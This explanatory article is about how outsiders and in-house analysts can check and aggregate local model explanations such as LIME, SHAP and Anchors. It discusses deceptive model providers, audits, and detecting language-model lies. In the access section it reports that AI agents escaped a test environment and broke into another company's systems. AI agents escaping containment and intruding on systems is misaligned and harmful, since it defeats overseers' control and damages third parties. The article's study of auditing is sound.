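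In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues used models that base decisions on a protected feature, such as gender or race, but cause LIME or SHAP to name a harmless decoy instead. They wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a decoy, and checked which scored higher in ten combinations of dataset and attack. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten. For one of the German credit models, it gave the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. A test that alters the most important feature was right in seven of the ten combinations, and one that alters the least important feature was right in three.

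These conditions favoured AXE because one feature determined every prediction, so people who shared it got the same prediction. The chest-pain model is harder for AXE. The table assumes that the dataset is large and that AXE takes a majority vote among the neighbours, using the features the explanation names.

| Explanation shows | Consistency | Sufficiency | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blood test and the image the model followed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
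| Only the image the model followed | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Always the heart scan | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Always the blood test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AXE gives the incomplete explanation a perfect score because three-quarters of the neighbours have the right prediction, so the majority vote is always correct. Averaging the neighbours' predictions instead would lower the score to 0.75, the same as sufficiency. Rawal and colleagues appear to do this when they score explanations of a single case. For one prediction of diabetes, with five neighbours, they report 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. If so, the gap between SHAP and integrated gradients is only one neighbour out of five.

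Because AXE relies on real cases, it can't show whether the model uses age or length of credit history if the two always rise together. Neighbours chosen by age are then the same people as neighbours chosen by history. An auditor could find out by changing one feature and not the other, but that requires an altered input. AXE also doesn't use the signs of the attributions. LIME gives Ben's loan −20, and an explanation that gave it +20 would get the same AXE score, even though it would mean that his debt had helped him.

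## Can outsiders detect false explanations by comparing many of them?

The tests described so far need genuine explanations, and a lender that fears a lawsuit may not supply them. The lender controls both the model and the explainer, and applicants see only what it sends them. Applicants could pool their letters, or a regulator could collect them, to try to find out whether the explanations are true. They would have each person's application, decision and explanation, but they couldn't inspect the model or submit invented applications.

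### Contradictory pairs

An outsider can never detect a false explanation from one letter alone. If the lender tells Carla that it refused her because she has no credit history, her refusal is consistent with that explanation, but also with many others. Countless different models would have refused her, and her case alone can't show which one the lender used.

A second case can show that an explanation is false. Ana has no credit history either, and the lender approved her. If the lender meant that it refuses everyone without a history, Ana's approval proves the explanation wrong. Two people form a contradictory pair when the stated reason applies to both of them but they received different decisions. Such a pair only disproves an explanation if the reason was given as sufficient for the decision. If Carla's letter had given the LIME value of −50 for her history, Ana's approval would not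 contradict it, because an applicant can be approved despite a negative contribution.

Randomly chosen pairs of applicants rarely contain a contradiction. If one pair in a hundred did, the group would have to compare about 300 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A single contradictory pair is enough to refute an explanation, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it.

### Explanations as claims about a region

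*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much outsiders can establish from a pool of explanations. It treats the explanation of an input *x* as a region *R_x* that contains *x*, paired with a simple classifier *g_x* that should reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. For an anchor, the region is the set of inputs that meet the anchor's rule, and *g_x* gives all of them the same label. For a gradient, the region is a small ball around *x*, and *g_x* is a linear classifier.

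The local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which the simple classifier gets the model's decision wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr)$$

For an anchor this is one minus its sufficiency. The auditor then chooses a threshold γ for an acceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanations reach or exceed it:

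$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl(L(x)\ge\gamma\bigr)$$

In the original loan model, suppose the lender explains the refusals of Carla and everyone else in her group with the rule "no history → refuse". That rule has a sufficiency of 0.5, so its local loss is 0.5. If everyone else gets a correct anchor and γ is 0.1, the explainability loss is 0.25, because Carla's group makes up a quarter of the applicants. The average local loss would be 0.125, the same as if every explanation failed for one case in eight. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use the threshold γ to distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

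Unlike the estimate of predictive consistency, this check doesn't require two people to receive the same explanation. It is enough for one person to fall inside another's region. How often that happens depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers:

$$\lambda=\inf_{x}\,\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}(x'\in R_x)$$

With the correct anchors, Ana's and Ben's rules each cover half of the applicants and Carla's covers a quarter, so λ is 0.25. A low λ means that the explanations are very local. At the extreme, the region contains only the applicant, so the local loss is zero but the explanation gives no information beyond the decision.

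### Why small regions need so much data

An auditor with *n* cases can expect about *n*λ of them to fall in the smallest region. With 1,000 applicants and a λ of 0.25, that is 250 people, which is plenty to check the rule. If λ is one in a million, the auditor needs a million applicants to expect even one. The amount of data required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

An auditor might hope to get by with less. A few cases from each region can't settle whether any one explanation is accurate, but perhaps weak evidence from thousands of regions would add up to a good estimate of the overall share of bad explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it need not. Let ε₁ be the relative error the auditor tolerates in the threshold γ, and ε₂ the error it tolerates in the estimated share, both below 1/48, and write ε for the larger of the two. For any auditing method and almost any distribution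 of data, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one-third whenever

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1-c_1\epsilon}$$

where *c₀* and *c₁* are constants. The exponent is slightly below one because, in a large sample, some regions collect more than their share of cases by luck.

The proof uses two possible situations. In one, about half of the explanations exceed the threshold, and in the other the share is about 4ε₂ higher, so no single estimate can be accurate for both. The models are built so that fewer than about 1/ε cases from a region give the auditor no information about which situation holds. In at least five-sixths of samples, each situation still has a probability of at least two-fifths given everything the auditor has seen. Any answer the auditor gives is therefore wrong with a probability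 of at least 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/3.

This worst-case result shows that no method detects false explanations from every small-region explainer. Poorly constructed false explanations could still contradict each other within the first hundred letters.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that works when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the cases into two halves and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs at most about

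$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^{2}}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^{2}\,\epsilon_1^{2}}$$

cases. Suppose the auditor wants to separate explanations that fail for more than 11 per cent of their region from those that fail for less than 9 per cent, so γ and ε₁ are both 0.1. The second term then comes to 40,000 for a λ of 0.25 and a million for a λ of 0.01. A cruder audit is much cheaper, because halving the precision ε₁ cuts this term to a quarter.

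A single unusual applicant with a tiny region can lower λ for everybody. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average label in a region around each point, which for an anchor amounts to estimating its precision on real cases. Their analysis offers a better guide than λ in α, the largest number of points that can be chosen so that none lies in another's region. They prove that people whose regions cover a share λ or less of the data make up at most 2λα of the population. If α is 50, for example, at most a tenth of applicants can have regions that cover a thousandth of the data or less, and an auditor could set those aside and check the rest. When there are very many small, separate regions, α is huge and the bound is too weak for this to work. Bressan and colleagues say that their result supports the earlier negative one.

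### Three spheres

How small are the regions of real explainers? Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg start with an artificial example. The data lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius, in a space of *d* dimensions, and each sphere holds a third of the points. The model gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the opposite label to the middle one. Now explain a point on the outer sphere with a ball and a linear classifier. They prove that any such explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most

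$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of the data.

The linear classifier makes errors because its boundary is flat and the spheres are curved. A point on the middle sphere and the point directly outside it on the outer sphere have opposite labels, but they lie so close together that the flat boundary rarely passes between them, so the classifier usually gets one of the two wrong. In the proof, this happens to at least two-thirds of such pairs, so the error rate among them is at least a third. These pairs fill at least half of any large region, so the error rate over the whole region is at least a sixth.

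A much smaller ball avoids the problem, because a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat. But the share of a sphere that lies within a fixed short distance of a point shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. That share is at most one in 81 with five dimensions and about one in 1.16 billion with 20. With 20 dimensions, the auditor would therefore need more than a billion cases to expect one inside the region.

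The example is deliberately hard. The gaps between the spheres shrink as *d* grows, and few real models would switch labels twice over so short a distance. The model also has a simple explanation, that the label depends on the distance from the centre, which is true everywhere and which anyone with a few hundred points could check. The difficulty arises because gradients and LIME describe a curved boundary with flat pieces.

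### Which explanations outsiders can check

The framework covers Anchors, LIME, and gradient methods such as SmoothGrad, but LIME and the gradient methods don't specify the region where each explanation applies. An auditor would have to ask the provider for it, and a provider that wants to avoid scrutiny has an incentive to claim that the region is small. The framework doesn't cover SHAP because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg can't assign it a region or a local classifier, so their result doesn't show whether anyone can audit SHAP values by pooling them.

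For images, they expect each explanation to apply only to an extremely small region. A SmoothGrad heat map follows the outline of one dog, and they see no reason to think the linear classifier it implies would work on almost any other natural photograph. Anchors for images has a similar problem. It measures coverage by pasting the highlighted part of a picture onto other pictures, so the region consists mostly of images nobody would take. This argument rests on published illustrations, not measured localities, but it is hard to see how one natural photograph could confirm or refute the explanation of another.

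Rules for tables with few columns are different because Anchors searches for the rule with the widest coverage. The farm worker's one-condition anchor in the Adult data covered more than 7,000 test records, so anyone with those records and their predictions could calculate its local loss of about 5 per cent without seeing the model. The lender's applicants could calculate the local loss of "full-size loan → approve" in the same way.

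An explanation can have a low explainability loss and still be false. The false rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students imitated the model's predictions almost perfectly, so they would pass the audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe their audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### When the provider is honest

An auditor can do better by choosing the questions, if the answers can be trusted. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (*XAudit*, 2022) studied whether explanations let an auditor use fewer questions to learn whether a model is sensitive to a given feature, such as gender. A model is sensitive to gender if it gives different predictions for some pair of inputs that differ only in gender. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of this kind until the predictions for a pair differ.

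For a linear classifier, one truthful counterfactual is enough to show which features the classifier ignores. The nearest input with the opposite prediction always lies in the direction of the classifier's weights, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. For example, the simple lender computes a score of 20 + 30*h* and approves applications at 40. The closest successful version of Carla's application has nearly seven years of history and still no loan, which proves that this lender ignores loans.

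Anchors are less dependable. A truthful anchor may add nothing to what the auditor learns from the prediction alone. Typical anchors are more helpful. On the Adult census data, an auditor who used them to reconstruct a linear model reached a smaller error with less than half as many queries as one who used only predictions.

Yadav and colleagues also tried decision trees, where the explanation is the path an input takes to its leaf. If the feature appears on the path, the auditor stops. If not, the auditor changes one value on the path to reach another branch and asks again. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but over 1,000 runs it explored far less on average.

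| Dataset and feature | Tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These savings don't conflict with the negative result, because the auditor in *XAudit* trusts the explanations and uses them to learn about the model, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether the explanations are trustworthy.

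Yadav and colleagues briefly consider a provider that lies. They see no way for the auditor to notice if every prediction and explanation comes from some other model. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can sample cases that meet an anchor's conditions and compare the observed precision with the claimed one. Under the standard bound they use, 738 such cases are enough to measure one anchor's precision to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. By comparison, 59 random pairs are enough to detect gender sensitivity with the same confidence if 5 per cent of pairs reveal it. They conclude that when the provider may well be lying, it is better to ignore the anchors and test the model directly.

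### What access would have to include

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are trustworthy, and that the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model. They don't specify what kind of access. Even permission to submit new applications would help a great deal, because the auditor could fill a small region with test cases instead of waiting for real applicants to turn up there.

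But those test cases have to be realistic, because the local loss counts errors on the lender's actual applicants. Bressan and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the model completely may be unable to learn the averages in each region, because these depend on how common each kind of case is. An auditor who receives the model's full code therefore still needs data about the applicants.

Query access also has a weakness that pooled letters lack, because a regulator who submits test cases sees only what the provider sends back, whereas Carla knows for certain that the lender refused her. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines this problem for audits that compare approval rates between groups, which a provider could pass by altering some of its answers. It proposes a protocol that prevents the provider from tailoring its alterations to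 the auditor's test set. The protocol protects predictions, and an audit of explanations would need the same protection for the explanations.

Cryptography can help outsiders detect false explanations. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object that consistency checks put the whole burden of proof on customers, who can't realistically gather enough explanations. Their system puts the burden on the provider. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it then sends a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The customer can verify this proof without seeing the private numbers in the calculation. Customer and provider each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the provider can't rerun LIME until it likes the result.

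For small neural networks, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, and each explanation used 300 altered copies, so the time needed for a large model remains unknown. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues note that the proof guarantees only that the lender ran LIME properly on the same model that made the decision. It doesn't guarantee that LIME describes the model well, or rule out that the owner trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations. With such a proof, Ana could be sure that her +20 came from LIME, and she would need fewer fellow applicants to catch a lie about that. She still wouldn't know how far the explanation applies beyond her own case.

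In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor does better by looking inside the model. They used small neural networks as the auditor on three audit tasks. In the task closest to detecting false explanations, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot those answers across about 240 classifiers it hadn't seen. The auditor's score was the chance that it rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

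With predictions alone, the auditor's score stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The total of about 0.69 is better than guessing but not enough to accuse anyone based on one response. The auditor judged each response separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well it could have done by comparing responses from the same model.

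Extra queries sometimes help more than access to the hidden layers. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks, while access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the third task, detecting lies by large language models, auditors given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than those given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But auditors that scored 0.99 with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Goyal and colleagues did not test explanations, so we can only guess how much of this applies to them. But their results suggest that a regulator should decide what it wants to detect before it negotiates for access.

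Companies resist such access because it may expose trade secrets and personal data, and the access they do grant can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

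## What does averaging many explanations reveal, and what does it hide?

Unlike the outsiders, an analyst who works for the lender can query the model, and she trusts the explanations because she computed them herself. But she has thousands of them and wants to know how the model behaves as a whole. Most analysts in this position average the explanations into a ranking of features.

### Mean absolute SHAP

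The aggregate SHAP value of feature *i* is the average size of its attribution, ignoring the sign:

$$\overline{\phi}_i=E_{x\sim\mu}\,|\phi_i(x)|$$

For applicants with ten years of history and no loan, SHAP attributes +25 to history and +10 to the loan in the original loan model. Across all four groups, the sizes of the history attributions are 5, 5, 25 and 25, which average 15. The size of the loan attribution is always 10, so history ranks first and the loan second.

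Averaging signed SHAP values instead of their absolute values would not help. SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction, so when the features are independent and the baseline is the same population, the signed values average to zero for every feature of every model. For example, if the score is the simpler 20 + 30*h*, and half of the applicants have no history (*h* = 0) and half have ten years (*h* = 1), their SHAP values for history are −15 and +15. These average to zero even though a longer history always raises the score.

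Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who regularly used explanation software. All ten relied on rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, for instance to check that a model used sensible features. But an average of 10 could mean 10 points for everyone or 100 points for one applicant in ten. Okeson and colleagues therefore compared the mean with three other summaries of the same SHAP values:

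- the range, from a feature's lowest attribution to its highest;
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th;
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most important.

The rankings differed considerably depending on the summary measure. For a model of the Adult census data, capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43) but were in the top three for 34 per cent.

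Seven of the developers then studied a model with the usual ranking and again with all four. The extra rankings made them less sure they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. Five said they would investigate features that ranked differently across the four, and one of them traced capital gain's high average to outliers. Another developer found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped values. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of these discoveries may have come from spending longer with the model. Several also doubted they would have time to compare four rankings at work.

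### Averaging over words

Every case in a table has a value for every feature, but most words in a collection of texts occur only a few times, so the choice between summing and averaging a word's attributions matters a great deal.

The LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues adds them up. It uses the total to choose a small set of explanations to show to a user. If *W_ij* is LIME's weight for word *j* in text *i*, the word's importance is

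$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

If "the" occurs in 400 reviews with a weight of 0.01 each time, and "dreadful" occurs in four with a weight of 0.5, their summed weights are 4 and 2, so "the" ranks higher. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tried two alternatives to summing. One averages a word's weight over the texts in which LIME gives it any weight, which puts "dreadful" far ahead. The other multiplies LIME's score by a factor that is close to 1 if the word matters mostly for one class and close to 0 if its importance is spread over many.

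To test the rankings, they deleted the highest-ranked words from each text, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell:

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_i^0)-f(x_i^k)\Bigr\rangle_i$$

Here *x_i^k* is text *i* without its *k* highest-ranked words, *f* is the probability the model gives to the class it first predicted, and the angle brackets denote an average over texts. A good ranking makes the score rise steeply with the first few deletions.

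Van der Linden and colleagues explained two neural networks, one that classified sentences by sentiment and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. LIME's own score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and the first words it selected mattered no more than average. The simple average and the class-weighted score both did much better, with the simple average slightly ahead on sentiment and the class-weighted score ahead on the 20 topics. The class-weighted score probably did better on topics because LIME explains only the predicted topic, so a word that is decisive for one topic gets low weights in posts about others, which lowers its average.

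The researchers tested each ranking on the same texts they used to build it. The results therefore show that a ranking can summarise how a model treats a given collection, but not that the summary would hold for another collection.

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, also average over the explanations that use a feature, but give more weight to those in which it dominates. If *E_j* is the set of explanations in which feature *j* has a nonzero weight, its score is

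$$S_j=\frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i\in E_j}\frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}\,|W_{ij}|$$

A weight of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the sum if the other weights in the same explanation add up to 0.5, but only 0.05 if they add up to 4.5.

Ahern and colleagues averaged explanations of a network that recognised handwritten digits to produce one picture per digit. They asked 83 people which of four methods best highlighted the pixels that distinguish each digit. NormLIME received 939 of the 1,660 votes and LIME 438. These votes are evidence of plausibility, since the voters could judge only whether the pictures matched their own idea of a 3 or a 9.

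In a second test, Ahern and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. Removing the half ranked lowest by either NormLIME or SHAP caused no extra errors. When they removed 60 per cent or more, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. NormLIME had a clearer lead when they ranked features computed inside the network instead of pixels. Removing the 80 per cent that NormLIME ranked lowest caused no extra errors, while using LIME's ranking raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. But a retrained network can learn to use whatever features remain. As Ahern and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures how useful the features are for recognising digits, not how much the original network relied on them.

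### Counting anchors

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) applied the same idea to Anchors. They tested every word in a text as a one-word rule and counted how often each word qualified as an anchor. The total count favours common words, which sometimes qualify by chance. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets a perfect score.

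Their solution compares a word's share of all anchors with its share of all non-anchors. Write *A⁺(w)* for the number of times word *w* was an anchor and *A⁻(w)* for the number of times it was not. The score, before a smoothing step that leaves the order unchanged, is

$$\tilde q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\Bigl(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Bigr)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. Mor and colleagues set it to 0.5, so the score is twice the first share minus the second. If "the" makes up 3 per cent of anchors and 6 per cent of non-anchors, it scores zero. If "broke" makes up 2 per cent of anchors and 0.1 per cent of non-anchors, it scores 0.039. A word that occurs once scores almost nothing because its share of anchors is tiny.

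For a classifier of spam in toy reviews, the top words for genuine reviews included "not", "it", "the" and "to" when the researchers ranked words by total count. When they used the average, the top words included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". With the new score, they included "disappointment", "broke", "small" and "waste", though "not", "but" and "it" were also in the top ten.

Mor and colleagues' deletion test did not clearly separate the new score from the total count, but it ranked the simple average last, even though the average had done well in van der Linden and colleagues' test. This is probably because van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from every text, whereas Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 highest-ranked words in the whole collection. If those 20 words are rare, most texts stay unchanged.

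Mor and colleagues also used the ranking to predict how a model would respond to new text. They wrote short sentences around top-ranked words and added each sentence to every text that had the opposite label. They then repeated this with a substitute that barely changed the meaning. The table shows how much the classifier's accuracy fell in four of their eight examples.

| Added sentence, with the top-ranked word and its substitute | Fall with top-ranked word | Fall with substitute |
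|---|---|---|
| "People should support/back others more." | 62% | 1% |
| "People shouldn't fret over this crisis/situation." | 62% | 2% |
| "It is just a small/usual item." | 60% | 8% |
| "I was a bit disappointed/unsatisfied with this game's performance." | 32% | 2% |

This is stronger evidence than the deletion tests because the altered texts were not used to compute the ranking. But the researchers wrote the sentences by hand, so we don't know how often a top-ranked word would have no such effect.

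Averaging also removes some of the noise in individual explanations, because random errors partly cancel across thousands of them. When Mor and colleagues let the Anchors software accept words with less statistical confidence, the computation ran faster and the final list improved slightly on most tasks. However, adding more explanations can't restore the direction lost in a ranking.

### Two models with the same averages

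If a model returns the product of two features, *f* = *x₁x₂*, and each feature is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the average prediction is 0. When only *x₁* is known, the expected prediction is still 0, because *x₂* is equally likely to keep or reverse the sign. Once *x₂* is also known, the expected prediction is *x₁x₂*. So *x₁* contributes 0 when it comes first and *x₁x₂* when it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average, *x₁x₂*/2. The same is true of *x₂*.

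| *x₁* | *x₂* | Prediction | SHAP value of *x₁* | SHAP value of *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

For both features, the signed mean is 0 and the absolute mean is 0.5. A second model, *g* = (*x₁* + *x₂*)/2, has SHAP values *x₁*/2 and *x₂*/2, which give the same means, so neither average distinguishes it from *f*. Yet raising *x₁* from −1 to +1 always adds 1 to the prediction in *g*, while in *f* it adds 2 when *x₂* is +1 and subtracts 2 when *x₂* is −1.

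The loan model has the same problem. The loan's SHAP values are +10 for half of the applicants and −10 for the other half, so the aggregate of 10 hides the change of direction. The aggregate is also only a quarter of the 40 points that a loan adds or removes. This is because SHAP compares each applicant with the average, which halves the effect, and then splits the interaction equally between the two features.

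A plot of the individual SHAP values preserves more information. For *g*, every case with *x₁* = +1 has a SHAP value of +0.5 for that feature. For *f*, half of those cases are at +0.5 and half at −0.5, so the analyst can see that something else determines the direction. Colouring the points by *x₂* would show that *x₂* determines it. With hundreds of features, few people would look at all the plots.

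### Adding direction and uncertainty to the ranking

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the direction separately. They select the features with the highest aggregate SHAP values and fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output, *f(x)*, from those features. Because the aim is to describe the model, they use its output rather than the true answer. They put all the variables on a common scale so that the coefficients are comparable.

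Each row of the resulting table gives a feature's aggregate SHAP value, its coefficient, a confidence interval and a p-value. Two other measures, fidelity and stability, describe the regression as a whole. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces. Stability measures how little the coefficients change when the researchers resample the cases and refit the regression.

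For the product model, both coefficients and the fidelity would be 0. For *g*, both coefficients would be about 0.71 and the fidelity would be 1. The φ-table therefore distinguishes two models that have identical SHAP rankings. For the loan model, the coefficients would be +0.6 for history and 0 for the loan, and the fidelity would be 0.36. An analyst would know from this that the loan matters but has no overall direction, and that a linear summary misses most of what the model does.

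Kim and colleagues also show that a feature can be important without consistently raising or lowering predictions, even when it doesn't interact with other features. If a prediction depends on the square of a feature, both very low and very high values raise it. The feature can then have a large aggregate SHAP value but a coefficient of zero.

The paper tested the method on artificial data with known effects. In 100 repetitions, about 56 per cent of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. The regression always gave the right sign to features with a truly linear effect, and it assigned a strong direction to directionless features about 7 per cent of the time. The table shows results for random forests trained on four of the paper's seven real datasets.

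| Dataset | Selected features without a clear direction | Fidelity | Stability (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Air Quality | 19% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| California Housing | 12% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bike Sharing | 36% | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The regression reproduced most of the housing model's behaviour, but its coefficients changed considerably from one resample to the next. Kim and colleagues prove that strong correlation between features can cause this, because a regression can shift weight between them and fit almost equally well.

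The confidence intervals treat the selected features as fixed, although SHAP chose them using the same cases, and Kim and colleagues note that the intervals don't correct for this. The intervals also describe one trained model, so they don't cover the differences between equally accurate models. A narrow interval doesn't mean that the direction describes the model well. In an experiment with power-plant data and an artificial outcome, the intervals contained the straight line's correct coefficient 99 per cent of the time, but the line hardly resembled the model, with a fidelity of only 0.07.

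### Splitting the cases into regions

When the direction of a feature's effect depends on another feature, the analyst can split the cases by that other feature and describe each group separately. In the product model, *f* = *x₁* when *x₂* = +1, and *f* = −*x₁* when *x₂* = −1. If she recomputes SHAP within each group, the values for *x₁* are *x₁* in the first and −*x₁* in the second, so both directions are visible.

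*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, a procedure that finds such divisions automatically. One version starts with a curve for each case, showing how the prediction would change if one feature varied and the others kept their values. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve, a common global summary. In the product model, the curve for *x₁* rises from −1 to +1 in half of the cases and falls from +1 to −1 in the other half. The partial dependence curve is therefore flat at zero, so *x₁* wrongly appears to have no effect.

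GADGET measures how poorly the average represents the individual curves. For feature *j* in region *A*, the mismatch at the value *x_j* is

$$\mathcal{L}_j(A,x_j)=\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(h_i(x_j)-\bar h_A(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

where *h_i* is the curve for case *i* and *h̄_A* is the average curve in the region. The procedure first subtracts each curve's own mean, so that cases with high predictions don't count as different merely because their curves lie higher. It then adds up the mismatch over a grid of values, tries every available split, and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total. It can repeat this within each part, like an algorithm that grows a decision tree.

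In the product model, all four curves are 1 away from the average at both ends, so the total mismatch for *x₁* is 8. After a split on *x₂*, the curves in each region coincide and the total is 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the mismatch reaches zero after enough splits if the analyst allows splits on every feature that interacts with those she wants to explain.

The researchers tested GADGET on an artificial outcome that rose with *x₁* when *x₃* was positive and fell with *x₁* otherwise. A small neural network trained on 500 cases learned this well, with an R² of 0.94 on new data (a perfect model would score 1). The global curve for *x₁* was nearly flat. GADGET made one split, at about *x₃* = 0, which removed almost all of the mismatch. For a model of bicycle rentals, they show that the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, which can't be seen in the average curve.

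For the four groups of loan applicants, one split on credit history is enough to separate the two directions of the effect. Real applicants would have every length of history in between. The effect of a loan reverses at five years, but even after a split there, the size of the effect would still vary on each side. More splits would reduce that variation but give the analyst more regions to read about.

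Some interactions are also hard to find one split at a time. If a model multiplies three features of this kind, splitting on *x₂* leaves the curves for *x₁* as mixed as before, because *x₃* can still reverse them. A procedure that stops when a split brings no improvement would stop at the first split and miss the interaction.

Splitting the inputs into regions helps only if the analyst doesn't then average across them. *GLEAMS* (2024) divides the inputs into boxes and fits a linear model in each, which preserves the direction of each feature's effect. Its global importance score loses that direction because it averages the absolute effects across boxes. An analyst can also avoid averaging by grouping similar explanations or by keeping a small representative set, as in *ExplainReduce* (2025).

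### A feature that matters but always gets zero

In all of these examples, every feature that affects the predictions has an aggregate SHAP value above zero. Many researchers rely on this and discard features whose aggregate is close to zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that discarding a feature can be a mistake even when its SHAP value is exactly zero for every real case.

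In their example, all the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The model's prediction clearly changes with the first feature as one moves around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. The explanation lies in the way SHAP treats an unknown feature. The standard version keeps the known features of the case and fills in the others with values from the rest of the data:

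$$v_S(x)=E_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{S^c})\bigr]$$

Here *S* is the set of known features and *S^c* the set of unknown ones. Combining one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position often gives a point off the ring. No real case occurs there, so the data don't constrain the model's output, but SHAP still uses that output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose outputs off the ring that cancel the first feature's effect on the ring.

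The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller example with only four kinds of case, all equally common. The model's outputs are as follows, with brackets marking combinations that never occur.

| | *x₁* = −1 | *x₁* = 0 | *x₁* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₂* = +1 | (+3) | 0 | (−3) |
| *x₂* = 0 | −1 | (0) | +1 |
| *x₂* = −1 | (+3) | 0 | (−3) |

When *x₂* is 0, *x₁* alone determines whether the output is −1 or +1. Yet the SHAP value of *x₁* at (+1, 0) is 0, because it averages the contributions of *x₁* over the two orders in which the features can be learned. The average output is 0. Learning *x₁* = +1 first means filling in *x₂* from the data, where it is 0 half of the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each. The expected output is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) + ¼ × (−3) = −1, so *x₁* contributes −1. In the other order, learning *x₂* = 0 leaves the expected output at 0, and learning *x₁* then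 raises it to +1, so *x₁* contributes +1.

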